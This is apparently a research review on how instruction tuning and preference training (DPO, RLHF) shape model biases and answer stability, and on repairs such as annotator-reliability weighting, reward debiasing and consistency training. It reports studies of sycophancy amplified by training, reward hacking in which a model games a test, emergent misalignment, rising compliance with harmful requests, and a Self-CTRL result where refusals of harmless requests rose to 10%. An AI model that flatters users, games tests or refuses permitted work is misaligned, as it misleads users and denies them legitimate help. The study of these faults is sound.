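*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) was an early report that tuning could make models more sensitive to irrelevant details. The study adapted three classic experiments on human judgment.

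In the decoy test, a model chooses between two products, then chooses again after the researchers add a third that is clearly worse than one of them. The third product should not affect the choice. In the certainty test, a model first chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The researchers then multiply both chances by four, which makes the $3,000 certain. People often switch to the certain sum, although the first option is still worth more on average. In the belief test, a model judges whether an argument is logically valid, and the bias is how much the believability of the conclusion affects that judgment.

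The score in each case is the difference in how often the model picks the target answer in the two versions.

| Model and stage | Certainty | Belief (valid arguments) | Belief (invalid arguments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3, after examples | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3, after RLHF | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, after examples | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
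| Mistral 7B, base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The decoy results had no clear pattern. Some scores rose, others hardly moved, and several were negative, meaning the decoy made the model less likely to choose the product it was supposed to promote.

Flan-T5, the tuned version of T5, scored higher than T5 even though it was trained only on example tasks, without any preference data. The GPT-3 models also acquired most of their belief bias from training on examples. Only the certainty effect suggests an influence from human preferences. It rose from 0.24 in OpenAI's example-trained model to 0.67 in the model that added RLHF, but attributing that rise to preferences assumes that RLHF was the main difference between the two models.

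The near-zero scores of the base models do not show that they reasoned well, because a model that answers at random or calls every argument valid also scores zero. The base models tended to respond to questions with more questions, so Itzhak and colleagues compared the probabilities of a fixed set of answers instead. A model can show a bias only if it responds to the content of the question, and tuning may have taught the models to do that. In the later cross-tuning experiment, which reduced this problem by comparing only tuned models, most of the differences in bias were attributed to the base model.

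### Example answers or preference data

*Value Drifts* examines the two stages separately, using copies of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models saved throughout training. Each copy answered 550 questions five times each, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral.

Training on example answers quickly changed the models' responses. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 points, reaching roughly its peak within the first 9% of training. The same model became 15 points more supportive of immigration when trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples.

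Preference tuning then changed the models' positions less. The paper describes the effect as minimal, which is fair for most of the published changes, but support on climate change rose by 27 points under SimPO, a variant of DPO.

The researchers suggest that the chosen and rejected answers in the two preference datasets mostly took the same position and differed in style, tone or length. To test this, they built a new dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supporting and one opposing answer. When the supporting answers were preferred, DPO made the small Llama model 53 points more supportive of immigration. Conventional RLHF had almost no effect even then. Its penalty on drift probably limited how much the model changed, since a weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

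This is a problem for the theory that models pick up annotators' indecision about contested issues. If annotators rarely choose between an answer that favours euthanasia and one that opposes it, the data will reflect little of their indecision about it. Preference tuning could still affect stability through other differences between the answers, such as how cautious they are or how much they agree with the user.

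However, *Value Drifts* measures a model's average position on a topic, not whether its answers stay the same when a question is reworded. A model could support immigration in half of its answers both before and after preference tuning, even if those answers came to depend much more on how the question is phrased.

The same limitation applies to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which tested a small OLMo 2 model for stereotypes. It measured how often the model gave the more stereotyped sentence in a pair the higher probability, so an unbiased model would score 50%. The score was 59.1% after training on examples, 59.9% after DPO and 59.4% during later reinforcement learning. These scores give no sign that preference tuning shifted the model much, though many changes on individual pairs could have cancelled out. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) similarly found no systematic effect of DPO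 or later reinforcement learning on how OLMo 3 models choose between risky options. Because it compared only versions already trained on examples, it cannot rule out a change at that earlier stage.

Even a clear jump after DPO is hard to attribute to DPO alone. Liu and colleagues point out that each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so results from a single sequence mix a stage's own effect with the effects of earlier stages. They therefore compared five sequences, with and without DPO and in different orders, and usually trained the earlier stages on evenly balanced opinions. Every sequence still had to begin with training on example answers, because the models could not otherwise answer in the required form.

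Sensitivity to the user's opinion rises most clearly at the preference stage. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested how models react when a user states a view or adds "right?" to a question. It covered four open models at the training stages their developers had published. Tuning made all four more likely to agree with a stated view. The sharpest rise came at the DPO stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, where the effect of stating a view grew from 19 to 42 points. Adding "right?" had less effect. In the smaller OLMo 3 7B, the effect rose from −1 point in the base model to 9 points after the final reinforcement learning. None of the base models reacted measurably to how confident the user sounded, but all four finished models did, by 10 to 28 points.

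These are real losses of stability, since the question stays the same and only the user's attitude changes. But they are not good evidence about human annotators. OLMo 3 7B's preference pairs came largely from AI models, and if the larger OLMo model learned from similar pairs, the jump at the DPO stage reflects the developers' choice of those AI models. The open models also may not represent the latest commercial ones, some of which are less swayed when a user adds "right?", perhaps because of a training step that the open recipes lack.

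## Whether repairing the data or the training makes answers steadier

If careless or undecided annotators make a model unstable, discounting their choices should make its answers steadier. If annotators' shared tastes are the cause, removing those tastes from the reward should help more. Researchers have tried both repairs, and have also replaced annotators with AI models and trained models directly to answer equivalent prompts the same way. Most of these experiments measured only whether the answers improved, not whether they became steadier, so they test the two explanations less well than they could have.

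### Discounting unreliable choices

The methods RE-PO and RGPO estimate how reliable each annotator is without knowing which answers are really better. Both use expectation–maximisation. They estimate which recorded choices are correct, use the result to estimate each annotator's reliability, and repeat these steps until the estimates stabilise.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model itself to check the records. Let p be the probability, according to the model as trained so far, that a recorded choice is right. Let η be the annotator's estimated reliability, meaning the share of their choices that are right. The probability that this particular record is correct is then

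w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Training counts each record as a vote of weight w for the chosen answer and 1 − w for the rejected one. The annotator's new η is the average of w over their records.

Suppose η is 0.9. If p is 0.5, w is 0.9. If the model gives the recorded choice a 5% chance of being right, w falls to 0.32. Ordinary DPO pulls the model towards the chosen answer with a strength proportional to 1 − p, while RE-PO replaces this with w − p. For the doubtful record, that reduces the strength from 0.95 to 0.27. By RE-PO's formula, w is greater than p whenever η is above one half, so a bad record only weakens the pull and doesn't reverse the direction of training, as Cao and colleagues write that it does.

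The tests of RE-PO used two small chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. With training data from MultiPref's 227 annotators, RE-PO raised the win rate from DPO's 39.3% to 44.4% for Llama 3 and from 26.4% to 28.8% for Mistral. The largest improvement over DPO was 7 points, after an adjustment for length. It came from Mistral on a dataset without annotator identities, where RE-PO had to treat all the choices as one person's. With other starting values for η, or other speeds of updating it, that gain fell to between 1.6 and 4.9 points.

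Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, compare annotators with one another instead. Their method, RGPO, gives each annotator a table of probabilities for recording A, B or a tie when the true preference is A, B or a tie. An annotator's reliability is the average of the three probabilities of being right. RGPO discards the pairs it estimates to be ties and weights the rest by how far reliable annotators agree:

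weight = (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1) / 2

H is the entropy of the annotators' votes, weighted by each annotator's reliability. It is 0 when the vote is unanimous and 1 when it is evenly split. If λ is 1 and five annotators are equally reliable, a pair they all agree on has a weight of 0.88, and a pair they split three to two has a weight of 0.51. The weighting is mild, since even an evenly split pair keeps a weight of 0.5.

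The table shows win rates for Llama 3 8B after training on MultiPref. Arena-Hard is a similar test with more difficult requests.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident choices | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without reliability estimates | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without weights | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
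| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from estimating reliability. The estimates also raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so much of the repair may come from leaving out contested pairs. Gains were much larger with SimPO. On HelpSteer2, SimPO had cut Llama 3's win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and RGPO raised it to 25.6%, still below the untuned model. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated judgments in the same position in each record as one annotator's, though they may come from several people.

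Both papers measured the quality of answers, but neither tested whether rewording a question changed the answer. One would expect better answers if errors in the data weaken real preferences, but one can infer little about stability from them. RGPO could even make answers to contested questions less stable. If training leaves out the pairs that divide annotators, the model may stay undecided about them, and models are most sensitive to a question's format when they are undecided.

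Neither method can detect a bias that all annotators share. If most annotators favour answers that agree with the user, their labels support one another, and the few who judge differently look unreliable. A careful annotator with unusual values looks unreliable too. Asking annotators the same question twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues propose, would help distinguish that annotator from a careless one. Distributional and group-wise reward models would keep the disagreement instead of discounting it.

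### Taking shared tastes out of the reward

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models exaggerate annotators' liking for lists and jargon, and tried to remove such biases with counterfactual examples. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. The chosen answer stayed the same. They then trained the reward models further on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons to keep the models from drifting too far from normal data.

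The repair cut conflicts between the reward models and the human majority from 39.4% of cases to 32.5%. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Conflicts with the majority fell most for vagueness, by 22.8 points, and jargon, by 17.1 points.

Conflicts rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, the feature most closely tied to instability, and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. The design encourages overcorrection because the feature appears only in the losing answer of every new pair, so a reward model can learn to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it.

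A reward model that disagrees more with human judges might still produce a steadier assistant if it disagrees because it scores flattery lower than they do. The experiment cannot show this because it did not use its reward models to tune an assistant. Its flattering answers also mostly praised the user and the question, whereas a test of stability would have to include users with opposite opinions and check whether the reward model still scored the same position higher.

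Shapira and colleagues, whose theorem gives the conditions under which tuning amplifies sycophancy, propose a correction to the reward itself. When a user holds a false belief, training would use

corrected reward = r − λA

where A is again 1 only for answers that endorse the belief. The smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing agreement is

λ = max(0, ln(m₁/m₀) / β)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers, and β is the optimisation pressure. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the model closest to the result of ordinary tuning among all models that agree with the user no more often than the starting model did.

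If the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 higher than an otherwise equal correction, then m₁/m₀ is e^(0.5β). The penalty is the logarithm of this ratio divided by β, so it is 0.5 at any pressure and exactly cancels the bonus. In the earlier example, tuning made answer X 86% likely for users who favoured it and 46% likely for the others. Applying the penalty for both kinds of user would return both figures to 70%.

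Real reward gaps are less uniform, so the right penalty depends on the pressure, β. In the case described earlier, in which a few excellent corrections outscored every agreeing answer, the penalty is about 0.40 when β is 0.5. It is zero when β is 2, because the corrections already outweigh the agreeing answers at that pressure. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This penalty keeps agreement from rising on average but allows it to rise on some prompts.

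They have not tried the penalty in training. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made answers less sycophantic when the reward model picked the best of several. To use the penalty, a developer needs a program that detects agreement, and people often express agreement indirectly, through what they leave out or how they frame a reply. Tuning would reward any answer that agrees in a way the detector misses. The formula also covers only false beliefs, so on matters of opinion a developer would have to decide separately to penalise agreement with either side.

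Even a perfect penalty would only return agreement to its level before preference tuning, which Yang and colleagues found was already high. A larger penalty could reduce agreement further, but that would not show that annotators caused it, since penalising agreement should reduce it whatever its source.

### Replacing annotators with AI models

An audit from August 2026 found large contradictions in AI models' judgments, although developers might hope that models would contradict themselves less than people do because they don't get tired or bored. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of a person's tastes and asked them to estimate in two ways how much that person would value flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

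Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $300 for flight A and $380 for flight B, and both cost $250. B is worth $80 more to the traveller, who should prefer it until its price rises by $80. The second kind of question asked for that price change. If the model answered $40, no single set of values could explain both answers.

Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 such questions, 15 times each, and compared the averages, so ordinary randomness between runs cannot explain the results. They divided the questions into nine groups by subject and by the person's tastes. For five of the six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, no single set of values fitted the answers in any group. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of four groups. The best-fitting set of values was typically off by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

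The two kinds of question gave measurably different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In one to six of the 48 comparisons, the results clearly favoured different offers. This resembles the conflict between choosing and pricing that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so their audit does not show whether models do worse than people. The audit also concerns prices, which a judge comparing two chat answers never has to name.

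Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested how consistently models judge chat answers. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 models compare every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. In the harder half of the test, a single model had written all six answers, so they were close in quality. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, changed their verdicts on nearly a quarter of those pairs, including changes from a win to a tie. Human judges were inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks, so the best models of 2025 were probably somewhat steadier than people.

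Feng and colleagues suggest that the judges made up a new standard for each pair of answers, even when the question was the same. When they had a judge write down its criteria first and apply them to every pair, inconsistency between the two orders fell by 16% and circular or otherwise contradictory rankings fell by 11%. Panels of several models helped by up to 15%. *FairJudge* (2026) trains AI judges with rewards for verdicts that stay the same across evaluation settings.

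More consistent judgments can still share a bias, such as the preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in AI judges. Neither Ford and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tuned an assistant on the judgments they tested. A direct comparison would tune two copies of one model, one on human choices and one on AI choices for the same pairs, and then measure how much each copy's answers change when the questions are reworded.

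### Training for the same answer

Consistency training directly trains a model to give stable answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) observe that a model often answers correctly until an irrelevant cue appears. They pair a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is, with a version in which the user says they like the wrong option. The model answers the plain question and is then trained to give the same answer to the version with the cue. The method needs no annotators because the model's own answer is the training target.

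A second method reduces the squared difference between the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while reading) on the two prompts, over the text they share at the end. A preliminary experiment suggested this would work. When the researchers copied the activity from the plain prompt into a small Gemma model as it read the version with the cue, the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally.

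Both methods made four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to choose a wrong answer the user had suggested, without lowering their accuracy on plain questions, which is direct evidence of greater stability. DPO on the same pairs, with the plain question's answer as the preferred one, worked very well on the smallest model but worst of all on Gemini. Training on old answers from GPT-3.5 generally did worse than training on the model's own fresh answers.

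The test used multiple-choice questions and cues similar to those in training, so it does not show that the models became steadier under ordinary paraphrase. The rate at which a model picks the suggested answer is also an imperfect measure, because the model would sometimes have picked that answer anyway. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which compares four methods on five models, subtracts the rate without the cue. If a model chooses a wrong answer 20% of the time without a suggestion and 50% of the time when a user suggests it, the suggestion accounts for 30 percentage points.

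These results show that developers can make a model steadier without repairing its preference data. The source of the instability remains unclear, because the same training would counteract a tendency learned from pretraining, example answers or annotators.

For paraphrases, *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model when its answer matches its answers to other wordings of the question. It also rewards correct answers, and this second reward matters. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports what happened when training only reduced the difference between answers to paraphrased yes/no questions about medical images. The model learned to give one answer, such as "yes", to everything. It was perfectly stable and useless for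 diagnosis. The researchers fixed this by adding a term for accuracy:

total loss = inconsistency + λ × error

Accuracy can be measured for medical images with known findings, but questions such as euthanasia have no correct answer to add, so a developer has to prevent this kind of collapse in some other way.

### Matching a model's rules to its behaviour

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train a different kind of consistency, between how a model describes its behaviour and how it behaves. They ask the model to state a rule for its behaviour, such as how it handles requests involving discrimination, and separately give it such a request. A judge scores whether the response fits the rule, and reinforcement learning rewards a match. The training can change the rules, the responses or both.

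The first test of Self-CTRL used a task whose answers could be checked exactly. A model learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads, and then had to state each coin's chance. For ten coins held out from Self-CTRL training, the R² between the stated chances and the model's own simulated flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model trained directly on the true chances of the other 90 coins did about as well, at 0.62.

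The second experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and requests that a model might reasonably refuse. To test the rules, Google's Gemini wrote requests that each rule implied Llama would refuse. Llama refused only 36% of them before training. After training that changed the rules, it refused 92%, and it still answered 99% of the requests that its rules implied it would answer. A user who read the new rules could therefore predict Llama's responses much better.

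Training the responses to fit the rules made the model safer. Its failure rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 15% to 0.5%. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. Pres and colleagues describe this as a small shift, but many users would notice it. The rules may also have mattered less than they appear to, since a comparison model trained with a judge that was given no rules did slightly better than this version on Gemini's test.

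Like the medical model, Self-CTRL had easy loopholes. A model whose stated rule is to refuse everything, and which does so, is consistent, and so is one whose only rule is "be safe". To close these loopholes, Pres and colleagues had to add a reward for engaging with requests, keep training the model to follow instructions, and use a panel of judges with different ethical theories, whose verdicts should give a vague rule a low score. They found greater stability in how the model applies its stated rule to new requests, but did not test whether it answers a request the same way when a user rephrases it.

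### When consistency reinforces a fault

A model can also be consistently bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open models one of four faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The faults were sycophancy; reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task; emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that follows training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice; and reliance on a misleading shortcut in restaurant reviews.

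The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in how often each fault appeared for the two methods Irpan and colleagues tested.

| Fault | Matching answers | Matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Misleading shortcut | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The other five methods have a model produce its own training answers. One generates three answers and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Another asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and a structured answer, and keeps those that agree. A third has the model revise its own draft. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in 25% of 174 runs, while emergent misalignment fell in 72% of 160 runs.

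Africa and Mani argue that consistency training suppresses inconsistent faults and strengthens consistent ones. The sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas the reward-hacking models tried many tricks. When two models of different sizes wrote training answers for the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

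It also matters which changes a method teaches the model to ignore. When a method compares a step-by-step answer with a plain one, both come from a prompt that contains the user's opinion. A model that always agrees with the user will give matching answers, and the method will keep them. The method would detect the problem only if it compared answers given to users with opposite opinions. A model can therefore become steadier across formats while its answers still depend on the user's opinion.

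This does not explain the first two methods, which compare prompts with and without an opinion and had reduced sycophancy in Irpan and colleagues' experiments. Africa and Mani point out that their models were already sycophantic, so even the answers to plain prompts were often sycophantic. This explanation is incomplete, because the plain prompt in their published example just asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion to agree with. The increase from matching answers was also inconsistent between runs and could be due to chance.

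In a control experiment, models trained on their own most likely answers, with no selection or revision. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy by only 0.7. With revision, sycophancy rose by 7.8 points. Training a model on its own output may therefore be enough to weaken an irregular fault such as reward hacking, while selecting or revising the answers seems to strengthen sycophancy.

The danger was much smaller for models that had already had alignment training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. The faults were also artificial, and models with natural ones may respond differently. But consistency training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, which measuring the four faults would not have revealed. On a separate test of this compliance,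 the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs.
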